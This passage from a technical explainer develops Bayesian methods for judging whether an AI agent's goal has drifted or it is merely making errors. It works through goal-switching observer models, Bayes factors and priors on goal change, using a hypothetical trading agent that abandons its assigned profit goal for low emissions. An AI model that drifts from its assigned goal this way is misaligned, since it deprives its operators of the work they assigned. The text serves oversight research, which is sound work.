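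Under M2, the observer's belief in the new goal also has a lower limit. After many ordinary actions, each four times as likely under the assigned goal as under the new one, the belief settles at 0.017, whether there are 20 such actions or 2,000. Two deviant actions then raise it to 0.57. An observer using M1, who assumes the agent has had one of the two goals all along and starts with them equally probable, would need 20 deviant actions to cancel 20 ordinary ones. M2 therefore gives old evidence less weight, which is useful if goals do change but makes the observer quicker to mistake a short run of bad luck for drift.

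The method is the same with more than two goals. The switching rule in Baker and colleagues' 2007 paper keeps the current goal with probability 1 − γ and divides γ equally among the others. Under this rule, an agent that picks a goal at random at every step has a γ of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of goals, because a random pick sometimes lands on the current goal. The 2009 paper uses γ = 1 for the same case, so the two papers' γ values aren't directly comparable.

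### Dating the change

These calculations are an example of online inference, which uses only the actions so far. Someone reviewing a finished record can estimate the agent's goal at an earlier step more accurately with retrospective inference, which also uses the actions after that step. For each goal, it multiplies the online belief at that step by the probability of all the later actions given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

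Only one action follows the fourth of the five deviant actions. If the agent had the new goal at step four, the relative probability of that last action is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85. If it still had the assigned goal, the relative probability is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. Weighting by these numbers raises the online belief that the agent had the new goal from 0.93 to 0.98. For earlier steps, the observer works backwards from the end of the record in the same way, one action at a time.

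| Deviant action | Online belief in the new goal | Retrospective belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two columns agree at the last action because no actions follow it. They differ most at the first action, which looked like a probable slip at the time but looks like the start of a new pursuit after four more actions.

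The same arithmetic gives a probability for each date at which the goal could have changed. If, for simplicity, the goal changes at most once, there is a 74% chance that it changed just before the first deviant action, a 19% chance that it changed between the first and the second, and only a 1.4% chance that it never changed. Each later date is a quarter as probable as the one before it, because the agent would have had to take one more deviant action by accident while it still had its assigned goal. If ordinary actions came before the deviant ones, the probability also falls by the same factor with each ordinary action further back from the first deviation.

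Actions that serve both goals equally well don't show when the goal changed. Suppose a trading agent spends ten steps reading reports, which it would do under either goal, and then starts buying low-emission stocks. The goal may have changed before any one of those ten steps, with equal probability for each. The first visible deviation can therefore come well after the change.

### What people infer

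Baker and colleagues tested the four models against human judgement. In Experiment 1, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving across a grid that contained a wall and three possible destinations, A, B and C. The researchers described the dots as intelligent aliens. When each animation paused partway, participants chose the most likely destination and rated the others relative to it.

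In some animations the wall had a gap. The most revealing of these showed an alien walking round the wall instead of through the gap, then taking a few steps that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. H rated the two nearly equal because it doesn't use earlier moves. When the alien then stepped clearly towards B, people immediately switched to favouring B. Only M2 matched people's ratings both before and after that step. H also reproduced the switch, but M3 did so only weakly, and M1 still rated A more likely.

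Experiment 2 used the same paths with 16 new participants and 95 stimuli. This time people saw the whole path, and the researchers then marked an earlier point on it and asked which goal the alien had in mind there. People's answers varied along the path. M1 and M3 can't reproduce this variation, because they assume that the final goal never changes and so produce the same answer at every point.

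The correlations in the table come from cross-validation, which guards against rewarding a model merely for having more parameters.

| Model | Correlation with people, Experiment 1 | Best-fitting values | Correlation with people, Experiment 2 | Best-fitting values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 0.82 | β = 0.5 | 0.57 | β = 0.5 |
| M2 | 0.97 | β = 2.0, γ = 0.25 | 0.95 | β = 0.5, γ = 0.65 |
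| M3 | 0.93 | β = 2.5, κ = 0.5 | 0.58 | β = 1.0, κ = 0.95 |
| H | 0.96 | β = 2.5 | 0.91 | β = 2.5 |

In Experiment 1, the best β was 0.5 for M1, which doesn't let the goal change, and 2.0 for M2, which does, although both models were fitted to the same judgements about the same paths. An agent choosing between a step towards its goal and a step away from it goes the wrong way 27% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 2% of the time at β = 2.0, so forbidding a change of goal makes the agent look much noisier. If an analyst fits a fixed-goal model to an agent's record, finds a low β and concludes that the agent is error-prone, part of that conclusion comes from assuming that the goal was fixed.

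H came close to M2 in Experiment 1 because all four models made similar predictions on most trials. Nearly all the largest errors of the models other than M2 came from the animations with a gap in the wall. Most behaviour doesn't separate the explanations, so the evidence for choosing between them comes mostly from a few well-chosen situations.

The fitted values of β and γ describe the observers more than the aliens, so choosing γ for a real agent is a question about priors. The paths were the same in both experiments, yet the best γ for M2 rose from 0.25 to 0.65 and the best β fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the wording of the second task played a part, since it mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. They also suggest that asking about earlier goals may have encouraged people to infer changes. In the 2007 paper's version of Experiment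 1, a γ of 0.10 matched people exactly as well as 0.25, so these data don't fix even the observers' γ very precisely.

A correlation of 0.97 also doesn't measure how often M2, or a person, correctly detects a change of goal. The researchers drew each path by picking a destination and a route through or round the wall. No agent planned the walk and then changed its mind, so there was no true answer to compare with people's judgements. The experiments are good evidence that people reason as if goals can change but usually persist, though they don't show whether people are right to do so.

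### Where a switching goal explains too much

M2 did badly in Experiment 3, in which 23 people predicted an alien's behaviour. Participants saw up to four paths by the same alien, from different starting points to the same destination, and then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. In some conditions every path made a detour through the same square, which suggests that the alien regularly had something to do there.

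M3's predictions correlated with people's at 0.96. The correlation for M1 was −0.03, because M1 always predicts the direct route. The correlation for an extended version of M2 was 0.54. It treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, and so predicted more arbitrary changes. People became more confident of a subgoal when the detour was longer and when it recurred from different starting points.

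Suppose an analyst suspects drift in a trading agent that buys low-emission stocks at the end of every quarter and returns to profitable ones each time. A recurring task, such as complying with a reporting rule that the analyst doesn't know about, explains this pattern better than a goal that repeatedly changes and reverts.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) criticises an earlier method that assigned a subgoal to each decision separately. That method ignored the order of decisions, and so discarded the context an observer needs to distinguish noise from a real change of intention. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against spurious changes by looking for a sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with as few switches as possible.

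### A fixed goal with changing competence

M1 and M2 both keep β constant, so neither covers an agent whose goal stays the same while its competence changes. Research on this case mostly concerns agents that improve. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models someone who gets better at an unfamiliar task while demonstrating it.

Their observer runs a separate simulated learner for each possible reward function. For each episode of behaviour, it proceeds as follows:

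1. It calculates the policy that each simulated learner would have at this stage of its learning.
2. It scores each reward function by how probable that policy makes the observed actions, and updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. It works out what rewards each simulated learner would have received for those actions, and lets each one learn from them before the next episode.

The way an agent changes can reveal its goal. In one example, an agent has two buttons, one that usually delivers an apple and one that usually delivers a banana. If the outcomes are instead completely random, an agent that already knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so its choices don't show which fruit it likes. But if an agent is still learning what the buttons do, and it presses the same button again after getting an apple, it probably likes apples.

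Giles and Chan also measured how much choosing the wrong model harms inference, using a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer treated a learning agent as fixed, the true reward function's probability was barely above 4% after 181 episodes. Treating a fixed agent as a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. With one intermediate type of learner, the true reward function's probability reached at least 20% across most of the wrong settings they tried. These simulations used simple learners, but they suggest that an observer should allow for changing competence, even with only a rough idea of how it changes.

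Other methods infer the goal from changes in the agent's policy alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for one fixed reward function that explains every policy update. It assumes that the observer can see the policy's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does not need the parameters. It groups neighbouring episodes, estimates one policy per group and compares successive groups. Larger groups reduce sampling error but mix episodes from different policies, so the method works only if the policy changes slowly. Tracking an agent's behaviour with a moving average involves the same trade-off.

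Both methods assume that the agent is improving. If the agent were getting worse, they would search for a reward function under which its changes count as progress, so a decline in competence would look like the pursuit of a different goal.

### Modelling a decline

The simplest way to model decline is to let β fall with time, for example by the same percentage at every step. Another way is to give the agent a hidden condition, competent or impaired, and a small chance of becoming impaired at each step. The observer can then track that condition with the same two calculations it uses to track a changing goal, and can consider impairment and a changed goal at once.

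Suppose a trading agent chooses among five stocks. One earns the most, one has the lowest emissions, and three have no particular merit. A competent agent has a 90% chance of buying the stock that best serves its goal and a 2.5% chance of buying each of the others. An impaired agent has a 20% chance of buying each stock. At every step, a competent agent with the assigned goal of maximizing earnings has a 5% chance of becoming impaired and a 5% chance of adopting low emissions as its goal instead, and both changes are permanent.

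The agent, known to be competent and on task at the start, now buys the low-emission stock. The probability is 58% that its goal has changed, 13% that it has become impaired, and 29% that it made an ordinary slip. If its next two purchases are also the low-emission stock, the probability of a changed goal rises to 99%. If they are instead stocks with no particular merit, the probability of impairment rises to 92% and that of a changed goal falls to 6%.

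In this example, the agent starts well and goes wrong at the same step under both explanations, so only the direction of the later purchases can distinguish them. The example favors the drift hypothesis because the observer knows which new goal to look for and because the error hypothesis leaves out systematic errors, such as misreading the emissions column as the profit column.

A falling β also can't make the agent's choices worse than random. If a competent agent with the assigned goal would clearly favour one of two options, and the observed agent reliably chooses the other, a falling β can't explain that. The remaining explanations are a changed goal and a systematic error.

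### Sudden switches and gradual drift

In M2, the agent switches from one goal to another in a single step. A goal might also change gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an earlier approach, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which treats an animal's reward function as a weighted sum of several goals whose weights vary smoothly with fatigue, satiation or curiosity. The paper proposes discrete switches instead.

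For two goals, the gradual version replaces the assigned reward function r₀ with a mixture:

r = (1 − w) × r₀ + w × r′

Here r′ is the new reward function, and w rises from 0 to 1 as the agent drifts. Suppose β is 1 and the agent has two options. The first is worth 4 units more than the second under the assigned goal, but 4 units less under the new one.

| Weight on the new goal, w | Chance of choosing the option that serves the new goal | Value of β that gives the same chance with no drift |
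| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 88% | None |
| 1 | 98% | None |

For this choice, the first half of a gradual drift looks exactly like a decline in competence. The agent picks the new goal's option more often than chance only after the halfway point. In a sudden switch, the probability of picking that option jumps from 2% to 98%, with no ambiguous stage. Gradual drift is therefore much harder to catch early, even if the agent ends up with the same goal.

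Recorded behaviour lends some support to sudden switches. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) modelled the paths of ten thirsty mice in a maze. The model recovered three goals, which they identify as finding water, returning home and exploring. The log-likelihood of held-out paths rose from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three, meaning that the three-goal version predicted them better. The single-goal version allowed only Boltzmann noise, so the improvement favours changing goals over random error but isn't evidence against more structured kinds of error.

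A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily have the right number of goals. When Sheng and colleagues modeled recordings of people steering a robot arm, the score rose with every goal they added, from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six. But with five or more, the segments became too short to interpret, and the additional goals captured brief adjustments of the gripper. An analyst who keeps adding candidate goals to explain an agent's record can expect a similar result.

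The chance of a switch may also depend on what has happened to the agent. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to reach a corner of a grid but sometimes runs into barriers. Each barrier adds 15 percentage points to the agent's chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner, up to a maximum of 90%. Their model keeps a running summary of the agent's history, and the model's estimate of the goal shifted sharply after repeated barriers. A model with no memory of past barriers predicted the actions almost as well but recovered the second goal somewhat less accurately. A language-model agent under repeated pressure to adopt a competing goal may also become more likely to switch as the pressure continues. If so, a constant γ would overstate the chance of a switch early in the run and understate it later.

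To tell whether agents drift gradually or switch goals suddenly, the analyst has to look at runs one at a time, because an average over many runs can look gradual in both cases. Suppose each agent that still has its original goal has a 5% chance at each step of switching suddenly and permanently to a second goal. The share that have switched is 40% after 10 steps, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. This share rises smoothly over time, although no agent ever holds a mixture of the two goals.

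## Calculating how strongly behaviour favours one explanation

The fixed-goal model M1 is a special case of M2, in which the goal can change, so M2's best fit to any record is at least as good as M1's, even if the agent never changed its goal. Comparing the models at their best settings therefore tends to favour the one with more settings to adjust. The Bayes factor avoids this by comparing how well each model fits the record on average over all the settings it allows.

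### Why averaging penalises flexibility

This average is the marginal likelihood:

P(actions | hypothesis) = ∫ P(actions | θ, hypothesis) P(θ | hypothesis) dθ

Here θ stands for everything the hypothesis leaves open, such as β, the new goal and the date of the change. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data after drawing θ at random from its prior. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible records must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that could produce almost any record can't give much probability to the one that occurred.

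Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with Mercury's orbit, which Newtonian gravity did not quite predict. Astronomers could explain the discrepancy with an unseen planet, debris or a modified law of gravity, but each of these could also have explained other orbits. General relativity fits only the observed orbit, so it has the higher marginal likelihood. A low β is flexible like the unseen planet. Baker and colleagues note that low values fit most action sequences moderately well but none closely.

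Suppose a trading agent makes 20 choices between two stocks. In every pair, one stock earns more and the other has lower emissions, and the gap in value is always the same, so the choices are equally easy. If the agent's goal is profit, the Boltzmann rule gives it the same chance p of buying the more profitable stock each time. If the error hypothesis allows any β, p can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

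This broad hypothesis, with every p in that range equally probable, can be compared with a narrow one in which p lies between 0.9 and 1. If the agent buys the profitable stock 19 times out of 20, the probability of that count is 0.30 under the narrow hypothesis and 0.095 under the broad one. The broad hypothesis includes every setting of the narrow one, but it puts four-fifths of its weight on agents that usually make more mistakes. If the agent buys the profitable stock only 14 times, that count is 59 times as probable under the broad hypothesis as under the narrow one. The penalty for flexibility is much smaller, at most a factor of 5 in this example.

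Some methods skip the averaging. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. This works when each candidate goal has one fixed set of action probabilities, because there is nothing to average over. Drift and error both have unknown parameters, so picking the best fit would favour the explanation with more parameters.

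### Twenty choices

Suppose that k of the agent's 20 choices serve the assigned goal of profit. Under the error hypothesis, p is uniform on 0.5 to 1. Under the drift hypothesis, the agent changed its goal to low emissions before the first of these choices, and p is uniform on 0 to 0.5. Both densities equal 2, so the probabilities of the record are:

P(record | error) = 2 ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ dp, from 0.5 to 1

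P(record | drift) = 2 ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ dp, from 0 to 0.5

Coin tosses give the ratio of these integrals without any calculus. Imagine drawing 21 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorting them. The number in position k + 1 has a density proportional to pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, which is the expression inside both integrals. It is above 0.5 exactly when k or fewer of the 21 numbers fall below 0.5, and each number has an even chance of doing so. If S(k) is the number of ways that 21 coin tosses can give k or fewer heads, then:

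Bayes factor for drift = (2²¹ − S(k)) / S(k)

For k = 4, S is 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 + 5,985 = 7,547. Since 2²¹ is 2,097,152, the Bayes factor is 2,089,605 / 7,547, or about 277. For k = 8, S is 401,930 and the factor is about 4.2. For k = 10, S is half of 2²¹, so the factor is exactly 1.

The ratio of 277 comes partly from fit and partly from averaging over settings. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes the marginal likelihood as the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. At k = 4, the best setting under drift, p = 0.2, gives this count a probability of 0.22, and the best under error, p = 0.5, gives it 0.0046, so drift fits 47 times better. The Occam factor is 0.43 for drift but only 0.074 for error, because under the error hypothesis only agents that choose almost at random produce behaviour close to the record. The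 ratio of the two Occam factors is 5.9, and 47 × 5.9 is 277.

So far the drift hypothesis has included agents that pursue the new goal hardly better than chance. But the definition of drift requires competence. If we instead require a drifted agent to serve its new goal at least 80% of the time, p becomes uniform on 0 to 0.2. At k = 10 the factor then falls from 1 to 0.005, or about 206 to 1 in favour of error, because a competent agent with the new goal would rarely buy the more profitable stock as often as ten times in 20. At k = 8 the factor goes from 4.2 in favour of drift to about 5 in favour of error. At k = 4 it changes very little.

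| Choices that serve the assigned goal, k | Factor for drift | If the drifted agent must be competent | If error includes a 5% chance of a misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 277 | 288 | 19 |
| 6 | 25 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

The last column returns to the original drift hypothesis and changes the error hypothesis instead, as the next part explains.

These figures also assume that the analyst knew which new goal to look for. Suppose instead that this goal was one of ten equally probable candidates, and that the other nine would give the agent no reason to prefer either stock, so it would choose at random. At k = 4, averaging over all ten lowers the factor from 277 to about 40.

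Counts also leave out the order of the choices. Suppose k is 10 because the agent bought the profitable stock ten times in a row and then the low-emission stock ten times in a row. Suppose also that the drift hypothesis gives the change an equal probability of coming before any one of the 20 choices, with p uniform on 0.5 to 1 before the change and on 0 to 0.5 after it. The factor in favour of drift is then about 7,800. If the analyst had known the date of the change in advance, the factor would have been about 128,000, which is 16 times larger. A sudden loss of competence doesn't explain this record well either, because an agent choosing at random from the eleventh choice onwards would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of buying the low-emission stock ten times in a row.

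### The ceiling set by a one-off misreading

The error hypothesis above contains only random errors. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent misread its instruction once, at the start, and then acted on the misreading just as a drifted agent would. Let R be the Bayes factor without misreadings. The new error hypothesis gives the record a probability that is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the probability under drift, so:

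New Bayes factor = R / (0.95 + 0.05 R)

At k = 4, the factor falls from 277 to 277 / 14.8, or about 19. As R grows, the new factor approaches 1 / 0.05 = 20, because each further choice is as probable after the misreading as after the drift. Even if an analyst watched 2,000 choices instead of 20, the factor would stay below 20. Someone who initially thought drift twenty times less likely than error could therefore at most approach even odds.

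The ceiling is 1 divided by the chance of the misreading, so a chance of 5% gives a ceiling of 20 and a chance of 1% gives a ceiling of 100. The analyst can't estimate that chance from the run itself and has to use other evidence, such as how often similar agents misread similar instructions. Fresh runs can raise the ceiling. If the chance is 5% and misreadings are independent between runs, two runs that go the same way raise the ceiling from 20 to 400. But if an ambiguous sentence in the prompt causes the misreading, every run may repeat it and the ceiling stays close to 20.

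The ceiling also depends on the misreading predicting the same record as drift. An agent that misreads its instruction at the start goes wrong from the start, so a record of ten profitable purchases followed by ten low-emission ones still favours drift by a factor of about 7,800. The ceiling applies again if the agent can misread something later, such as a table whose columns change places halfway through the run.

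Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse a related problem in which more evidence eventually becomes less convincing. In their model of police line-ups, each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally probable at first, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because agreement among that many witnesses suggests a biased line-up.

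A faulty tool could make a longer run of purchases weaker evidence for drift. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, there is a 1% chance that a broken ordering system turns every purchase into the low-emission stock. Six low-emission purchases in a row then favour drift by a factor of 24, but twenty in a row favour it by only 10 and a hundred by only 3. The factor falls back towards 1, rather than levelling off as it does with a misreading, because the broken system would produce the same unbroken run whatever the agent's goal.

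### When the sums are too large

In the 20-choice example, one integral does all the averaging. No such shortcut exists for agents that make partial plans, which is why the algorithm by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues follows a limited collection of simulated agents, or particles. The same kind of method can estimate a marginal likelihood, because the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each predicted from the ones before. For one hypothesis, it runs as follows:

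1. Draw a number of particles from the prior, each with its own goal, its own β and anything else the hypothesis leaves open.
2. At the next step, work out the probability each particle gives to the action the real agent took, and average these probabilities over the particles.
3. Copy the particles that predicted the action well, drop those that predicted it badly, and return to the second step until the record ends.
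4. Multiply all the averages together.

*Biips* (2014), which describes a software package for these methods, gives the general formula. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true marginal likelihood. The Bayes factor is calculated as a ratio of two such estimates, and this ratio is not guaranteed to be unbiased. Long records also make estimation harder, because the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the length of the run, according to a result cited in *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025).

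An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time, and this is likely with drift. Suppose the chance of a change of goal is 1% per step and the analyst uses ten particles. At the step where the real agent changes its goal, there is a 90% chance that no particle does so. The estimate for drift is therefore much too low in most repetitions. In the rest, at least a tenth of the particles have the new goal when only a hundredth should, so the estimate is much too high. One remedy is to make half the particles change their goal at each step, then compensate by multiplying their weights by 0.01 / 0.5 and the weights of the other particles by 0.99 / 0.5.

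Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that ten particles per goal were enough to rank goals well when their model of the planner matched the agent. But their agents' goals never changed, and estimating a Bayes factor takes more precision than ranking goals. A simple way to test the estimate is to repeat the calculation with new random draws and then with twice as many particles. If the factor moves from 5 to 50, the estimate isn't stable enough to use yet.

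### Scoring predictions instead

The marginal likelihood can depend heavily on priors that the analyst chose without much thought. For the record with k = 4, an analyst might make β times the gap in value uniform on 0 to 100 under the error hypothesis, thinking that this wide range is neutral. Nearly all of these values describe an agent that almost never makes a mistake, so the factor in favour of drift rises from 277 to about 13,700, even though the agent is the same. If the range is 0 to 1,000, the factor is about 137,000.

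Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show why the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the prior. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest. They prove that, if the order of the data doesn't matter, the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of cross-validation scores over every possible size of held-out set, from one observation to all of them. Some of these scores come from predictions made with little or no data, so they depend more on the prior than on the fitted model.

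Their remedy is to fit on some of the data and score only the predictions for the rest. They tested it on 100 simulated points scattered around a sloping line. With a very vague prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood wrongly favoured a flat line. When they fitted on a tenth of the points and scored the rest, the sloping line scored higher under every prior they tried.

The same remedy works for the trading agent. Suppose two of its four profitable purchases come in the first ten choices and two in the last ten. If the analyst fits both hypotheses to the first ten choices and scores them on the last ten, the factor in favour of drift is 9.4 with the original prior and 9.5 with the vague one, whether its range ends at 100 or 1,000. However, the first ten choices no longer count as evidence.

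As Lotfi and colleagues point out, the marginal likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicted the record from the beginning, whereas a held-out score measures how well it predicts new data after being updated on the rest. If we again allow a 5% chance of a misreading, the held-out factor drops from 9.4 to 1.5. By the eleventh choice, the earlier choices imply, under the error hypothesis, that the agent probably misread its instruction, so this hypothesis predicts the remaining choices almost as well as drift does. That is the right result for predicting what the agent will do next on the same task, but for a diagnosis it leaves out how improbable the misreading was to begin with.

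How the analyst splits the data also matters. The proof by Fong and Holmes doesn't apply to a run in which the goal may have changed partway, because much of the evidence is in the order of the steps. If the analyst holds out steps at random, they can end up fitting the model to later steps that reflect the new goal and then using it to "predict" earlier ones. They can avoid this by holding out whole runs, or by fitting the model to the start of a run and scoring its predictions of the rest.

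### When neither explanation fits

Even when the Bayes factor for drift is 277, both hypotheses may be badly wrong. This is a danger with language models because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges, the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, are unlikely to hold for them.

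*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a check for goals missing from the list. In the experiments, a robot arm infers what a person wants from the way the person moves it. The robot infers β together with the objective instead of using a fixed value. If the most probable β is low for every objective on the list, the robot concludes that the person probably wants something else, and it can stop and ask.

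Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 objectives, which gave different weights to moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with a high β. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, an aim that none of the 19 objectives included, the robot assigned all of them about equal probability and estimated β to be close to the lowest value available. In a separate study with 12 people who corrected the robot as it moved, this check reduced mistaken learning from corrections the robot couldn't represent. It made no significant difference when the robot could represent them.

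The check fails when a listed goal resembles the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the people protecting their clothes also kept the cup well away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Clumsiness can also cause a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually instead of straight away, and the robot couldn't clearly identify the objective until it had combined all 12 demonstrations.

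The error hypothesis predicts a low β under the assigned goal, but β can also be low because the analyst hasn't thought of the right goal. At k = 10, the best-fitting β is 0 under both profit and low emissions. The record then favours neither goal, and it may come from an agent that chooses at random or from one that is competently pursuing a third goal.

A posterior predictive check can often separate these cases. The analyst fits a hypothesis to the record, uses it to simulate many new records, and looks for features of the real record that the simulations almost never reproduce. Suppose each of 20 pairs of stocks contains one local company, which is the more profitable choice in ten pairs and the less profitable in the rest. The agent buys the local company every time. It therefore makes the more profitable choice in only half the pairs, and the fitted β for the profit goal is close to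 0. But if the agent followed the Boltzmann rule with either profit or low emissions as its goal, it would buy the local company all 20 times in fewer than one simulation in a million. So the agent isn't choosing at random, and the analyst's list probably lacks a goal related to local companies.

The check can also reveal that a model has left out a change of goal. If p is constant, every order of ten profitable and ten low-emission purchases is equally probable. Only two of the 184,756 possible orders consist of ten purchases of one kind followed by ten of the other. Observing either one is therefore strong evidence against any constant p, whether the analyst has labelled p as error or drift.

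Someone who tries thousands of features will eventually, by chance, find one that looks improbable, so it helps to choose the features beforehand. The analyst should also test the fitted hypothesis in new situations. This would have exposed the robot's mistake about the laptop, since people who care about laptops should avoid them from every starting position. Baker and colleagues' formula for predicting future actions supplies the predictions to test.

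A failed check does not show which assumption is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people make mistakes, and in general behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and how the agent makes mistakes. If the analyst adds a new goal, the old record is poor evidence for it, because the analyst chose the goal to fit that record. The Bayes factor for the new goal should be calculated from choices the agent makes afterwards.

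## Prior probabilities for goals and for goal change

To turn the Bayes factor of 277 into a probability of drift, the analyst needs prior odds. Suppose the analyst thought there was a 1% chance that the trading agent had changed its goal by the first of its 20 choices, or prior odds of 1 to 99. The agent then makes only four profitable purchases. Multiplying 1/99 by 277 gives posterior odds of 2.8 to 1, so the probability of drift is about 74%. If the error hypothesis includes a 5% chance of a misreading, the Bayes factor falls to 19 and the probability of drift is about 16%.

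To arrive at a figure like 1%, the analyst has to judge how likely the goal is to change, which goal would replace it, and when.

### From a chance per step to a chance per run

Models such as M2 use a switching probability γ for each step. If γ is constant, the goal survives one step with probability 1 − γ and n steps with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one change in n steps) = 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ

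| γ | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Arjmandi writes of agents that act over hundreds or thousands of steps, and over that many steps a γ that looks small can make drift almost certain. The γ of 0.25 that best fitted people's judgements in the first experiment by Baker and colleagues implies a better than 80% chance of a change within ten moves. That may suit an alien in a maze, but nobody would deploy a trading agent they believed changed goals that often. It is safer to choose a probability of drift for the whole run first and then calculate γ from it. A 1% chance over 20 steps corresponds to a γ of about 0.0005, and a 1% chance over 1,000 steps to about 0.00001.

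A long run makes it more likely that the goal changes somewhere, but not that it changes at any particular step. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the agent plainly pursues profit until step 600 of 1,000, then plainly pursues low emissions. Relative to no change, the prior odds are 1.7 to 1 for a change at any time, but only 0.0015 to 1 for a change at step 600. An analyst who multiplies the Bayes factor for a change at step 600 by the odds for the whole run overstates the odds of drift more than a thousandfold. The calculation has to include the uncertainty about the time of the change exactly once, either in the prior odds or in the averaging that produces the Bayes factor.

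A constant γ is a simplification. *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that agents' failures cluster at a particular stage of a run, and that coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail. It also names context compaction, in which software compresses the agent's earlier history to save space, as a mechanism that could cause drift at identifiable moments. Suppose γ is 0.01 at each of five compactions and 0.00001 at each of the other 995 steps. The chance that the goal changes during the run is then about 6%, and the five compactions account for more than four-fifths of it. A turn towards low emissions just after a compaction is therefore much better evidence of drift than the same turn elsewhere, though a compaction could also cause a misreading.

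The prior on the date of the goal change matters most over stretches where the agent's actions suit both goals equally well, because the analyst's estimate of the timing then comes entirely from the prior. Such stretches may be common, since *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from locally plausible actions.

### Sharing the prior among possible goals

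The 74% also depends on assigning the whole 1% to low emissions. Suppose instead that the analyst divided the 1% equally among 50 possible new goals, and that an agent with any of the other 49 would almost never have produced this record. Low emissions then has a prior probability of 0.02%, and a factor of 277 raises it to about 5%.

Analysts can easily miss this step because they often think of the candidate goal only after seeing the behaviour. For example, an analyst notices a run of low-emission purchases, thinks of low emissions as a possible goal, and gives it the entire 1% prior that they would have given to "some other goal" beforehand. They then report a probability of 74% when the correct figure is 5%.

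In the extreme case, the analyst proposes that the agent's new goal was to buy exactly these 20 stocks in this order. A competent agent with that goal would produce the record with near certainty, so the Bayes factor is about 14 million. But before seeing the record, the analyst had no more reason to consider this goal than the equivalent goal for any other possible sequence, and there are just over a million sequences. Dividing the prior equally among all these goals reduces the factor to 13 and the probability of drift to 12%. The hypothesis that the agent tossed a coin for each purchase has the same factor, because these goals together also make every sequence equally probable.

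Baker and colleagues give an everyday example of reading too many goals into behavior. A person's walk home from work usually includes small deviations, and an onlooker could explain each one as an errand, to the market one day and the post office the next. Because enough errands can explain any path, they give goals with more subgoals a lower prior.

Looking at behaviour to get ideas is legitimate as long as the calculation corrects for it. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied a version of the block-stacking task in which the goal could be almost any English word that the blocks could spell, which meant between 145 and 807 candidates. Their algorithm doesn't start with the full list. After each action it proposes a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, and gives each proposal g this weight:

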